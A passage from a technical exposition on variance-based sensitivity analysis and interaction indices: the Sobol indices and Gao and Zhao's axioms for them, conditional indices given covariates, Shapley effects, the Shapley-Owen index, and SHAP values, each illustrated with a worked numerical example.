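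Gao and Zhao then showed that the indices are all values of one probability measure. This measure can be pictured as picking a variance component at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance. In the running example, the probabilities are 0.4 for the component of X1, 0.1 for X2, 0.4 for the pair X1 and X2, and 0.1 for all three features together.

The statement "X1" is true if the chosen component contains X1. Other statements combine features with "and", "or" and "not". Gao and Zhao call the collection of all such statements the explanation algebra. The familiar indices are the probabilities of particular statements:

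| Statement | Index | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Total index of X1 | 0.9 |
| X1 or X2 | Total index of the pair | 1.0 |
| X1 and X2 | Total interaction index | 0.5 |
| X1 and X2 and not X3 | Second-order index | 0.4 |
| X1 and not X2 and not X3 | First-order index of X1 | 0.4 |
| Not X3 | Closed index of X1 and X2 | 0.9 |

For three features, a Venn diagram can display the whole measure. Each feature has a circle whose area is its total index, and the circles divide the diagram into seven regions, one for each variance component. In the running example, the circle of X3 has an area of 0.1 and lies entirely inside the overlap of X1 and X2. That overlap has an area of 0.5, so 0.4 of it lies outside the circle of X3. For a linear function the circles would not overlap, and for the product X1·X2·X3, with features that average zero, they would coincide.

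Gao and Zhao proved that any one of four families of indices, taken over all sets of features, determines the entire measure. The families are the variance components, the closed indices, the total indices and the total interaction indices. The total interaction indices, for example, give the probability of every statement that uses only "and". Two probability measures that agree on all of these statements must agree on every statement, by a standard theorem of probability. Mazo and Tournier (2024) use the same connection in algebraic form in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, where they first estimate all the total indices and then compute the closed indices and variance components from them by linear transformations.

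Zhao describes the theorem as essentially a reformulation of functional ANOVA. It is useful because it lets us apply general facts about probability to the indices. For instance, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Every component contains at least one feature, so the total indices sum to at least 1, which is the Efron-Stein inequality. Subtracting the probabilities of all pairwise overlaps from the sum of the probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability that at least one event occurs. In the running example, the unnormalized total indices sum to 16 and the pairwise overlaps to 7, so the variance of f, which is 10, has to lie between 9 and 16.

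### Axioms for the measure

The unifying measure shows that the indices fit together, but one could still ask why anyone should choose these indices in the first place. Gao and Zhao answer with six axioms for how much of an output a statement about independent features explains:

1. **Symmetry.** The order in which one lists the features makes no difference.
2. **Totality.** All features together explain as much of the output as the output explains of itself, and this amount is not negative.
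3. **Continuity.** The total amount to be explained changes continuously with the distribution of the output.
4. **Linearity.** The amount that all features except X1 explain is an average over the values of X1. For each value, one fixes X1 and measures how much the other features explain of the resulting function.
5. **Additivity over outputs.** If the output is the sum of two independent features, the amount the two features explain of the sum equals the amount they explain of one plus the amount they explain of the other.
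6. **Additivity over statements.** If two statements cannot both be true, the amount explained by "one or the other" is the sum of their separate amounts.

The first five axioms imply that the amount explained by a set of features equals its total index, up to a constant factor. The sixth extends this measure to all other statements, including "X1 and X2", through inclusion-exclusion.

The proof first uses totality and additivity over outputs to show that the total amount for a sum of independent variables is the sum of their separate amounts. Lutz Mattner showed in a 1999 paper that, for variables with finite moments, the only continuous and non-negative quantity with this property is the variance or a multiple of it. Linearity then determines how much a subset of features explains. The amount explained by all features except X1 must be the average of Var(f | X1), which is their total index.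 Repeating the argument removes further features.

Gao and Zhao call linearity the key axiom for justifying the total index. If every set were assigned its closed index instead, the measure would still use the variance and satisfy the other five axioms, but it would violate linearity. For example, when X1 and X2 are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the closed index of X2 for the product X1·X2 is zero. Linearity requires it to be 1, because X2 determines the output completely once X1 is fixed. Without linearity, inclusion-exclusion could also produce negative interactions. In the running example, applying it to the closed indices of X1 and X2 gives 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.4.

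Mazo and Tournier also observe that any assignment of numbers to sets of features leads to a decomposition of the variance, as long as the empty set gets zero and the full set gets the variance of f. Requiring the parts to add up to that variance is therefore far too weak to single out one index.

Linearity is also the axiom most open to dispute. It gives a feature full credit for every interaction it takes part in, whereas the Shapley effect splits that credit equally among the features involved. It also measures the importance of the other features by an average over X1, but someone worried about rare situations might prefer the largest value over all settings of X1, which would violate the axiom.

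### Whether the axioms compel the use of variance

The variance is the only option for someone who accepts the conditions of Mattner's theorem. To show what each condition excludes, the table applies five other measures of spread to a single feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and to the sum of two such features.

| Measure of spread | One feature | Sum of two features | Condition it violates |
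|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 2 | None |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.41 | Additivity |
| Entropy, in bits | 1 | 1.5 | Additivity |
| Fourth cumulant | −2 | −4 | Non-negativity |
| Range | 2 | 4 | Continuity |

The fourth cumulant, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are, is additive but can be negative. The range is also additive, but a value that occurs once in a billion cases can double it. Excluding these two measures seems easy to accept. The additivity requirement matters more, because it excludes the standard deviation and the entropy, which are both respectable measures of uncertainty.

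The interaction is zero for every sum of independent features only if the measure of spread is additive over such sums. For example, X1 + X2 has no interaction, but if we measure spread by the standard deviation and keep the other axioms, X1 and X2 each explain 1 and together explain 1.41, so inclusion-exclusion gives an interaction of 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59. With entropy, the same function has an interaction of half a bit. Anyone who defines interaction as a departure from additivity and accepts linearity must therefore also accept the fifth axiom, and with it the variance.

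For other purposes, the variance can be replaced with another measure of uncertainty. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) proposes defining the closed indices first and obtaining the interaction terms from them by alternating sums, so that the terms still add up to the total. These terms may be harder to interpret. With the standard deviation, the interaction term of X1 + X2 would be 1.41 − 1 − 1 = −0.59. Even with the variance, the terms cannot always be read as percentages of the output's variance. *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest* (2023) notes that this reading relies on the features being independent.

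The axioms also do not determine the scale of the output. For the four-cell table of probabilities, the total interaction index is about 7% on the probability scale and exactly zero on the log-probability scale, and the index satisfies all six axioms on both scales.

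## Measuring an interaction within levels of other covariates

The total interaction index requires independent features, but in real data other variables often influence several features and make them correlated. In a car insurer's data, for instance, income may affect both the age and the brand of a customer's vehicle, but the two may be unrelated among customers with the same income. We call variables held fixed in this way covariates and write them as Z. Zhang and Gao extend the total index and the total interaction index to this setting.

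### Definitions and assumptions

To measure the interaction between X1 and X2 given Z, we draw a case and then redraw X1 and X2 from the distribution they have among cases with the same value of Z. The double difference Δ₁₂ combines the same four predictions as before, with Z and all other features fixed. We compute its variance separately at each value of Z, average these variances over the distribution of Z, and divide by four times the overall variance:

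I₁₂|Z = E[Var(Δ₁₂ | Z)] / (4·Var(f)).

Zhang and Gao call this the interaction explainability. Their total explainability of a set of features S uses a simple difference D_S, the original prediction minus the prediction after redrawing every feature in S:

T_S|Z = E[Var(D_S | Z)] / (2·Var(f)).

Without covariates, these are the total interaction index and the total index from the previous sections.

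The features must be mutually independent given Z, meaning that among cases with the same Z, knowing some features doesn't help predict the others. Functional ANOVA then works separately at each level of Z, and Var(Δ₁₂ | Z)/4 is the sum of that level's variance components that contain both features 1 and 2. The inclusion-exclusion rule also holds at each level, so I₁₂|Z = T₁|Z + T₂|Z − T₁₂|Z.

Some survey experiments meet this requirement because the researchers assign each attribute at random. When a few features remain dependent, one can merge them into a single feature, but then one cannot measure the interactions among them.

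If the analyst is studying a real outcome instead of a model's predictions, there must also be no unmeasured confounding given Z, meaning that among cases with the same Z, the features are independent of the outcomes each case would have under every possible setting of the features. This fails, for example, if doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients and Z does not include how sick they were. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022) point out in *Confounder Selection* that observational data alone cannot test this assumption. We don't need it when studying a black-box model, because we can compute the model's prediction at any input.

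### Total explainability in terms of conditional expectations

Total explainability compares predictions before and after a redraw, but for a real outcome we observe only one of the two. Zhang and Gao therefore rewrite this measure using conditional expectations, which can be estimated from data. For a model f, where X₋S stands for the features outside S, the derivation has four steps.

1. Fix Z and X₋S. Since the features are independent given Z, the features in S and their redraws have the same distribution and are independent of each other. The two predictions are therefore independent draws from one distribution.

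2. Half the mean squared difference between two such draws is their variance, Var(f | X₋S, Z).

3. D_S averages zero at every level of Z, so its variance there equals its mean square. Averaging over X₋S and Z gives E[Var(D_S | Z)]/2 = E[Var(f | X₋S, Z)].

4. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Therefore

T_S|Z = (E[f²] − E[(E[f | X₋S, Z])²]) / Var(f).

For a real outcome Y, Zhang and Gao also assume that Y is a function of the features and covariates plus an error that stays the same when the features change, so the error cancels from D_S. In the formula, E[Y | X, Z] replaces f in the numerator and Var(Y) replaces Var(f) in the denominator.

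Without the assumption about the error, the data generally give only a range for what all the features together explain. *Heritability* (Lei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula is then a lower bound. An upper bound is E[Var(Y | Z)]/Var(Y), because the features cannot explain more than the variance that remains after fixing Z.

### A covariate that is independent of the features

In the running example, suppose X3 is the covariate. Since the coefficient of X1·X2 is 2 + X3, the interaction is stronger at X3 = +1.

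| | X3 = +1 | X3 = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variance of the double difference** | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| **Interaction (the row above divided by 4)** | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| **Variance of f** | 14 | 6 | 10 |

Dividing the average interaction of 5 by the overall variance of 10 gives an index of 0.5, the same as without conditioning. X1 and X2 have the same distribution at both levels of X3, so conditioning on X3 doesn't change how we redraw them. The original index also held X3 fixed during each redraw. The interaction between X1 and X2 is therefore the same whether we treat X3 as a third feature or as a covariate.

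### A covariate that influences both features

Conditioning matters when the covariate influences the features. Suppose Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, each feature independently equals Z with probability 0.9, and f = X1·X2. The two features agree in 82% of cases. Treating them as independent would give an index of 1.

Once Z is known, each feature has a mean of 0.8·Z and a variance of 0.36. We can write X1 = 0.8·Z + e1 and X2 = 0.8·Z + e2, where e1 and e2 are the deviations from these means. Because Z² = 1, multiplying out gives

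X1·X2 = 0.64 + 0.8·Z·e1 + 0.8·Z·e2 + e1·e2.

Given Z, each of the two middle terms depends on only one feature, so part of the product has become main effects. For example, when Z = +1, X2 is usually +1 as well, and the product then simply equals X1. Each main effect has a variance of 0.64·0.36 = 0.2304, and the interaction e1·e2 has a variance of 0.36² = 0.1296. The total is 0.5904, so

I₁₂|Z = 0.1296/0.5904 ≈ 0.22.

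The formula written with conditional expectations gives the same result. Here f² is always 1 and E[f | X2, Z] = 0.8·Z·X2, whose square is 0.64. X1 and X2 therefore each have a total explainability of (1 − 0.64)/0.5904 ≈ 0.61. Together they explain everything, so the interaction is 0.61 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.22.

The function is the same in both calculations, and its double difference is ±4 whenever both features change. But given Z, both features change in only about 3% of redraws, compared with 25% if they are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The index is therefore 1 for a hypothetical population in which the features vary freely, but 0.22 for the variation that remains among cases with the same Z.

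Mixing the two approaches does not work. If we keep the original correlated cases but redraw the features without regard to Z, the formula gives 1.52, and a share of the variance cannot exceed 1. Lei and colleagues found a similar problem in a definition of heritability, which can also exceed 1. That definition in effect compares a child with a version of the same child who has the same parents but genes from an unrelated family.

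### The choice of denominator

Zhang and Gao divide by the overall variance, so the covariate Z has its own share, Var(E[f | Z])/Var(f). By the law of total variance, the rest is what all the features explain together given Z. Z's share includes only its main effect, because its interactions with the features count toward the features' share.

In both examples above, the covariate's own share is zero because the average prediction is the same at both levels. Adding 3·X3 to the running example raises the overall variance from 10 to 19 and gives the covariate a share of 9/19, or 47%. The interaction is still 9 at one level and 1 at the other, because every prediction at a given level shifts by the same amount. But the interaction index falls from 0.5 to 5/19, or 0.26, because the overall variance is larger.

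The alternative is to divide by the variance within each level. In the running example this gives 9/14, or 0.64, at X3 = +1 and 1/6, or 0.17, at X3 = −1, and adding 3·X3 changes neither. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Sobol' Indices via Basis Decomposition* (2026) computes indices this way at each fixed value of the conditioning variables. It approximates the model by a polynomial chaos expansion, a sum of uncorrelated polynomials, with coefficients that depend on the conditioning variables. The running example already has this form, with coefficients 2, 1 and 2 + x at X3 = x, so the interaction's share is (2 + x)²/(5 + (2 + x)²). This formula gives the share at every level without further runs of the model. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space* (2026) applies the method to conditioning variables that are uncertain because of a lack of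 knowledge, and also divides by the conditional variance.

The plain average of the two within-level shares is 0.40. To recover 0.5, we have to weight each share by its level's variance, 14 and 6.

The overall variance is the better denominator for comparing several pairs of features with each other or with the covariate, because all the shares then refer to the same total. The within-level variance suits questions about a single group, such as how much of the variation among 40-year-olds comes from an interaction. However, a large share of a very small variance may not matter in practice.

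### Average strength, strength at one level and variation across levels

People who want to know about an interaction "given age" could mean any of three things:

| Question | Measure | Running example, given X3 |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the interaction within levels, on average? | I₁₂\|Z | 0.5 |
| How strong is it at one level? | Var(Δ₁₂ \| Z)/4 at that level | 9 or 1 |
| How much does it change between levels? | Three-way interaction with Z | 0.1 |

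The average can hide a strong interaction in a small group. If X3 were +1 in only 10% of cases, the average would fall from 5 to 1.8, although the interaction in that group would still be 9.

An interaction can have the same strength at every level of another covariate and still differ between levels. For the function X1·X2·X3, the interaction between X1 and X2 has a variance of 1 at both levels of X3, but its sign reverses, so the function is entirely a three-way interaction. The function X1·X2 has the same interaction strength at both levels but no three-way interaction. Telling these two functions apart requires comparing the signed double differences across levels.

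*Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters* (2020) summarizes the interaction between two yes/no exposures by a weighted average of the signed interactions at each covariate value. The average keeps the direction, which is useful if the interaction has the same sign everywhere, but opposite signs can cancel, as they would for X1·X2·X3 with equal weights.

The strength can also differ between levels simply because the features vary more at one level than at another. For f = X1·X2, the interaction's variance is 1 at a level where each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, but 0.13 at a level where each is +1 with probability 0.9.

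Gao and Zhao divided 36,566 US-born adults in a 1994 dataset into eight age groups and measured how much of the variance in the logarithm of income sex, race and education explained in each group. According to Zhao, the interaction between sex and education accounted for 1.2% of the variance among people aged 25 to 29 and 3.0% among those over 60. In 2018 data, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6%.

The 1994 figures might mean that the financial return to education differed more between men and women in the older generation, or they could reflect a different spread of education or income in that group. Gao and Zhao's results also changed considerably when they estimated the conditional distributions in other ways, so a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence of a generational change.

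### Which variables to hold fixed

Every set of covariates that removes confounding gives the same average treatment effect. The interaction index can differ between such sets, because Z also determines how much the features vary when we redraw them.

For example, let f = X1·X2, where X2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability and X1 equals Z with probability 0.9. If X2 is independent of both X1 and Z, the features are independent and unconfounded with or without conditioning on Z. Yet the index is 1 without Z and 0.36 given Z, because conditioning turns the other 0.64 into a main effect of X2. Choosing the covariates therefore partly means choosing which variation in the features is of interest.

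In genetics, the parents' genes are a natural choice for Z because, once they are fixed, chance determines which of them a child inherits. In one of Lei and colleagues' numerical examples, a trait is the sum of two genes' effects and noise. The genes explain 67% of the variance in the whole population but only 33% given the parents' genes, because genetic differences between families no longer count. Lei and colleagues say the right covariates depend on the study design. In a plant breeding experiment, for instance, they might be the control variables.

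For a real outcome, the covariates must also remove confounding. Guo and colleagues review several rules for choosing them when there is a single treatment:

- **Common causes.** This rule keeps only covariates that affect both the treatment and the outcome. It can miss a necessary covariate if some of the common causes are unmeasured.
- **All pre-treatment covariates.** This rule can introduce bias. Suppose a covariate has two unmeasured causes, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome. Holding the covariate fixed makes these two causes dependent on each other, which creates a spurious association between treatment and outcome.
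- **Causes of the treatment, the outcome or both.** Under a technical condition, this rule removes confounding whenever any subset of the measured covariates can do so.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) also recommends using causes of the treatment, the outcome or both. This seems the best starting point for interactions too, where it would cover the causes of either feature. However, a variable that affects only a feature narrows the redraws, as Z did in the example with an index of 0.36. Such a variable is worth including only if the features would otherwise be dependent or if the question requires it.

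Both features need this treatment because an interaction concerns what changing both of them would do. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, contrasts this with effect modification, where the effect of one variable differs between groups defined by another. Measuring effect modification requires control only for the confounders of the first variable. Researchers often do not clearly distinguish the two. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a scoping review, covers 107 studies of race and ethnicity as effect modifiers. Of these, 23 described their approach only with terms such as "interaction" or "stratification", and four discussed confounding of the effect modifier, which was unnecessary for their question.

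### Omitting a covariate that is needed

Leaving out a confounder can make two features appear to interact when they do not. In an example from VanderWeele, a drug's effect on blood pressure depends on a person's genotype, and the genotype also influences hair colour. The drug's effect then differs between people with different hair colours, although dyeing their hair would not change the effect.

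For example, suppose the outcome is the product of drug and genotype, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and hair colour matches genotype in 90% of people. The formula in conditional expectations attributes 64% of the variance to an interaction between drug and hair colour if genotype is not included as a covariate, and none if it is.

Leaving out a covariate can also hide a real interaction. VanderWeele describes a diet drug that works differently when children exercise more. If children who exercise more also eat more sugar, the influences of exercise and sugar on the drug's effect can offset each other, and the drug may appear equally effective at all levels of exercise.

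Even a covariate unrelated to the features can be important for a real outcome. In the earlier trait β·G·E₂ + E₁ with β = 2, the gene G explains a third of the variance through its interaction with the environmental factor E₂. The formula gives this correct value if researchers measure E₂ and include it in Z, but it gives zero if they don't, because the gene has no effect on the average trait. When E₂ is left out, it becomes part of an error whose influence changes with the gene, which violates the assumption that the error stays the same. Lei and colleagues' best bounds in this example are one third to two thirds with E₂ measured, and they widen to 13% to 100% without it.

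### Including a consequence of the features

Holding a consequence of a feature fixed can remove the effect we want to measure. Suppose a training programme raises pay only by improving workers' skills, and raises it more in one industry than in another. Programme and industry then interact in their effect on pay. But the programme makes no difference among workers with equal skills, so including skill in Z would remove the interaction.

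*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) notes that adjusting for such an intermediate variable can create spurious associations as well as remove effects. For instance, motivation may raise both skill and pay. Among workers with equal skills, those who needed the programme to reach that skill level are probably less motivated, so the programme could seem to lower pay.

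Conditioning on a common consequence of two features causes a further problem, because it makes them dependent. Suppose X1 and X2 are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z records whether at least one of them is +1. Among cases where at least one is +1, each feature is −1 a third of the time, but they are never both −1. Redrawing them separately within this level of Z would produce that impossible combination one time in nine.

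*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* advises against controlling for variables determined after the treatment, although it notes that this is sometimes harmless and can even improve precision. The advice concerns causal effects on an outcome. An auditor who instead wants to know how a lender's model directly uses two features can reasonably hold the model's other inputs fixed, even those that the two features influence, as long as the two features remain independent given all those other inputs.

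## How Shapley values share out interaction variance

In the running example, the total indices of the three features add up to 1.6 because they count each interaction once for every feature in it. The first-order indices leave interactions out, so they add up to only 0.5. Song, Nelson and Staum write in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often report both indices because neither deals adequately with interactions. Shapley effects divide each interaction's variance among the features involved, so the three effects add up to 1.

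### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The game assigns a worth v(S) to every set S of players, with v(∅) = 0. A player's marginal contribution to a set is the change in worth when that player joins, and it usually depends on which players are already in the set. A player's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players can join one at a time.

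Suppose one musician can earn 4 alone, another can earn 1 alone, and together they earn 9. The first musician adds 4 by arriving first and 9 − 1 = 8 by arriving second, for an average of 6. The second adds 1 by arriving first and 9 − 4 = 5 by arriving second, for an average of 3. These averages are their Shapley values, and they add up to 9.

For d players, the formula is

Sh_i = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

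where the sum runs over all sets S without player i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In other words, we average the marginal contributions within each set size and then average across the sizes.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values add up to the worth of the full set. Players who contribute equally to every set receive equal values. A player who never contributes receives nothing. If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two games.

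### Shapley effects

In 2014, Owen applied the Shapley value to variance. The features are the players, and the worth of a set is its closed Sobol index, multiplied by Var(f) if the results are to be in units of variance. In the running example, the worths in units of variance are 4 for X1, 1 for X2, 0 for X3, 9 for X1 and X2 together, 4 for X1 and X3, 1 for X2 and X3, and 10 for all three.

| Features already present | Contribution of X1 | Contribution of X2 | Contribution of X3 |
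|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One other (average) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Both others | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| **Shapley effect (average)** | **6.33** | **3.33** | **0.33** |

For example, the 6 in the second row is the average of the 8 that X1 adds when X2 is present and the 4 that X1 adds when X3 is present.

There is a quicker way to the same numbers. With independent features, the worth of a set is the sum of all variance components inside it, so a component enters the total when the last of its features joins. In a random order, each of its features is equally likely to be the last. On average, each therefore receives an equal share of the component:

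- X1: 4 + 4/2 + 1/3 = 6.33
- X2: 1 + 4/2 + 1/3 = 3.33
- X3: 1/3 = 0.33

With correlated features one can still average over the orders, but the result is no longer an equal split of variance components.

*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* notes that using total indices as the worth gives the same Shapley effects. A component then enters the total when the first of its features joins the coalition, and each of its features is equally likely to be first.

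*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that each Shapley effect lies between the feature's first-order and total indices. For X1, the effect of 0.63 lies between the indices of 0.4 and 0.9. Since a feature gets at least 1/d of every component it belongs to, its Shapley effect is at least its total index divided by d. A Shapley effect of zero therefore means the feature has no influence.

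Shapley effects include interaction variance, but they aren't enough on their own to detect interactions. For example, the additive function 2.52·X1 + 1.83·X2 + 0.58·X3 has no interactions, yet it has the same Shapley effects as the running example, up to rounding. Subtracting a feature's first-order index from its Shapley effect shows that the feature interacts, but not with which others. The gap between total and first-order indices has the same limitation.

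### The Shapley-Owen interaction index

Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019), in *A Shapley-Owen index for interaction quantification*, extended Shapley effects to pairs and larger sets of features. For a pair, their index uses a double difference of worths instead of predictions:

v(S ∪ {1,2}) − v(S ∪ 1) − v(S ∪ 2) + v(S).

This is the extra variance that X1 and X2 explain together, beyond what each adds separately to S. The Shapley-Owen index averages it over all sets S of the other features, first within each set size and then across sizes. In the running example, there are only two such sets:

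- Without X3, the double difference is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4.
- With X3, it is 10 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 5.

The average is 4.5, or 0.45 of the variance. The first value, 4, gives the second-order index of 0.40, and the second gives the total interaction index of 0.50. The three indices differ only in how much of the three-way component they count:

| Index | Weight of the pair's own component | Weight of the three-way component | X1 and X2 | X1 and X3 |
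|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order Sobol index | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley-Owen index | 1 | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Total interaction index | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The weight of one half comes from treating the pair as a single player that shares the three-way component with X3. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives the general formula, in which a component with t features has a weight of 1/(t − 1) in the index of any pair it contains. A ten-way component has a weight of only 1/9, so the Shapley-Owen index can be small for two features that interact mainly through high-order terms.

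We can also read the index as the change in one feature's Shapley effect when another feature is always present rather than always absent. If X2 is present from the start, X1 contributes 8 or 9, depending on whether X3 has joined, for an average of 8.5. If X2 never joins, X1 contributes 4 whether or not X3 has joined, so the difference is again 4.5.

Despite their name, these indices don't divide the interaction variance exactly. In the running example, the indices for the three pairs add up to 0.55, while interactions account for 0.5 of the variance. Giving each pair a third of the three-way component would make the totals match, and the pair X1 and X2 would then get 0.43. The choice between the two methods depends on which of Shapley's conditions one wants to keep for pairs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) lists three proposed definitions of a Shapley interaction index,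 each based on different axioms.

When features are independent, the index is a weighted sum of variance components, so it is never negative and cannot show whether an interaction is synergistic or antagonistic, although Rabitti and Borgonovo suggest that it can. When features are dependent, the index can be negative, but its sign then reflects shared information. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) trained a neural network on 986 medical insurance premiums. Age and number of surgeries had a clearly negative index because they provided overlapping information about the premium, but being over 50 and having had two or more surgeries jointly raised the predicted premium.

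### SHAP values and their variance

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also uses Shapley values, but it divides a single prediction instead of the variance. The worth of a set of features is the average prediction when those features keep their values from the case at hand and the others vary, minus the overall average prediction. SHAP values can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the prediction and the overall average prediction.

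Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that SHAP values are combinations of functional ANOVA terms. Each term is divided equally among its features, just as Shapley effects divide each variance component. For X1 in the running example,

SHAP₁ = f₁ + f₁₂/2 + f₁₂₃/3 = 2·X1 + X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3/3.

The table shows the four cases with X1 = +1. The average prediction is zero, so the SHAP values in each row add up to that row's prediction.

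| X2 | X3 | Prediction | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 | SHAP value of X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 6 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| +1 | −1 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.67 | −2.33 | −0.33 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.33 | −1.67 | 0.33 |

Changing X1 to −1 only reverses the sign of its SHAP value, so the variance of that value is the average of the four squares, (11.11 + 7.11 + 0.44 + 1.78)/4 = 5.11. We can also calculate it from the terms. They are uncorrelated, and dividing a term by 2 or 3 divides its variance by 4 or 9, so

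Var(SHAP₁) = 4 + 4/4 + 1/9 = 5.11.

The Shapley effect of X1 is 6.33. It differs from the variance of X1's SHAP values because the Shapley effect squares each term before dividing it among the features, while the variance of the SHAP values divides each term before squaring. X1 therefore gets half of the pair's variance component in the Shapley effect and a quarter in the variance of its SHAP values.

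The variances of the three features' SHAP values are 5.11, 2.11 and 0.11, which add up to 7.33. The remaining 2.67 of the model's variance comes from the covariances between the SHAP values. Those of X1 and X2, for example, each contain half of the term 2·X1·X2, so they tend to rise and fall together.

A feature's Shapley effect equals the covariance between its SHAP value and the prediction if the features are independent. The ANOVA terms are then uncorrelated with one another, so for X1 the covariance is 4 + 4/2 + 1/3 = 6.33. Anyone who already has SHAP values for many cases can therefore estimate Shapley effects with almost no extra work.

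Borgonovo and colleagues describe another method, which Mase, Owen and Seiler proposed in 2020. For each case, it defines the worth of a set of features as the squared difference between the average prediction given those features' values and the overall average prediction. The resulting Shapley values, averaged over all cases, exactly equal the Shapley effects, even if the features are correlated. The values for individual cases can show where a feature matters. Age had the largest Shapley effect across all the insurance customers, but organ transplants had the largest effect among those aged 30 to 40.

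People often summarize SHAP values by averaging their absolute values. In the running example, this gives 2.00 for X1, 1.17 for X2 and 0.33 for X3, or 57%, 33% and 10% of their sum. The Shapley effects are 63%, 33% and 3%. X3's share is three times as large in the first summary, mainly because variance involves squaring, which shrinks small values relative to large ones. Borgonovo and colleagues note that there is no unique way to aggregate values for single predictions, and recommend comparing any such summary with an index defined for the whole dataset.

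### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values apply the Shapley-Owen formula to a single prediction. For X1 and X2, they combine the pairwise term with half of the three-way term:

f₁₂ + f₁₂₃/2 = 2·X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3/2.

When all three features are +1, the value is 2.5. Its sign shows whether the interaction raises or lowers this prediction. The variance of the value is 4 + 1/4 = 4.25, while the Shapley-Owen index, in units of variance, is 4.5. For X1 and X3, the variance is 0.25 and the index is 0.5.

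The mismatch disappears if no terms are split. Counting only the pairwise term gives 2·X1·X2, whose variance of 4 matches the second-order index. Counting the three-way term in full as well gives (2 + X3)·X1·X2, whose variance of 5 matches the total interaction index. Splitting causes a mismatch because giving a term a weight w multiplies its variance by w², which equals w when w is 0 or 1 but not when it is one half.

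*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) defines an interaction measure for single predictions that counts the three-way term in full. The measure is the original prediction, minus its average over X1 and its average over X2, plus its average over both, with all other features fixed. When all three features are +1, the average over X1 is 1, the average over X2 is 2 and the average over both is 0. The measure is therefore 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3, which equals the full interaction, (2 + X3)·X1·X2.

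### The two choices behind an explanation

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) organizes these and many other methods by two choices.

The first is the distribution used to replace features outside a set. A baseline method gives them fixed values, a marginal method draws them from the data regardless of the features in the set, and a conditional method draws them from cases that match the set's feature values. When all three features are +1 in the running example, the SHAP values are 3.33, 2.33 and 0.33 with the marginal distribution. With a baseline of −1 for every feature, they are 4.67, 2.67 and 0.67, because they now add up to the rise from −2 to 6 instead of from 0 to 6. Marginal and conditional methods agree when features are independent.

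The second choice is how to credit interactions. A pure effect ignores the higher-order terms, a partial effect includes a fraction of them, and a full effect includes them completely. For the variance in the running example, the results are:

| | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 4 (first-order index) | 6.33 (Shapley effect) | 9 (total index) |
| X1 and X2 as a group | 9 (closed index) | 9.5 | 10 (total index) |
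| Interaction of X1 and X2 | 4 (second-order index) | 4.5 (Shapley-Owen index) | 5 (total interaction index) |

The same scheme can divide up a single prediction or a model's predictive performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) apply it to performance in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Their method, SAGE, defines the worth of a set of features as the reduction in prediction error when the model can use them. With squared error and the model's own prediction as the outcome, this reduction is the variance the set explains, so SAGE values are Shapley effects. With real outcomes the two can differ, because a model may rely heavily on a feature that doesn't make it more accurate.

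Comparing pure and full effects can show interactions that a single score would miss. In a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect on the variance but a strong full effect, largely through interactions with latitude and longitude. They also studied a language model that scores sentiment. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive partial effect, because it interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

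The choice of distribution can matter just as much. In a synthetic test by Fumagalli and colleagues, one of four features had no influence on the outcome, yet the conditional method gave all four equally high pure effects when the correlation between features was 0.9.

### Variance around a single prediction

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by dividing the variance of predictions near one case among its features. It adds random noise to the features and defines the worth of a set of features as the variance that remains when they keep their original values. Fixing an influential feature reduces the variance, so its Shapley value is negative, and a larger reduction means a more important feature.

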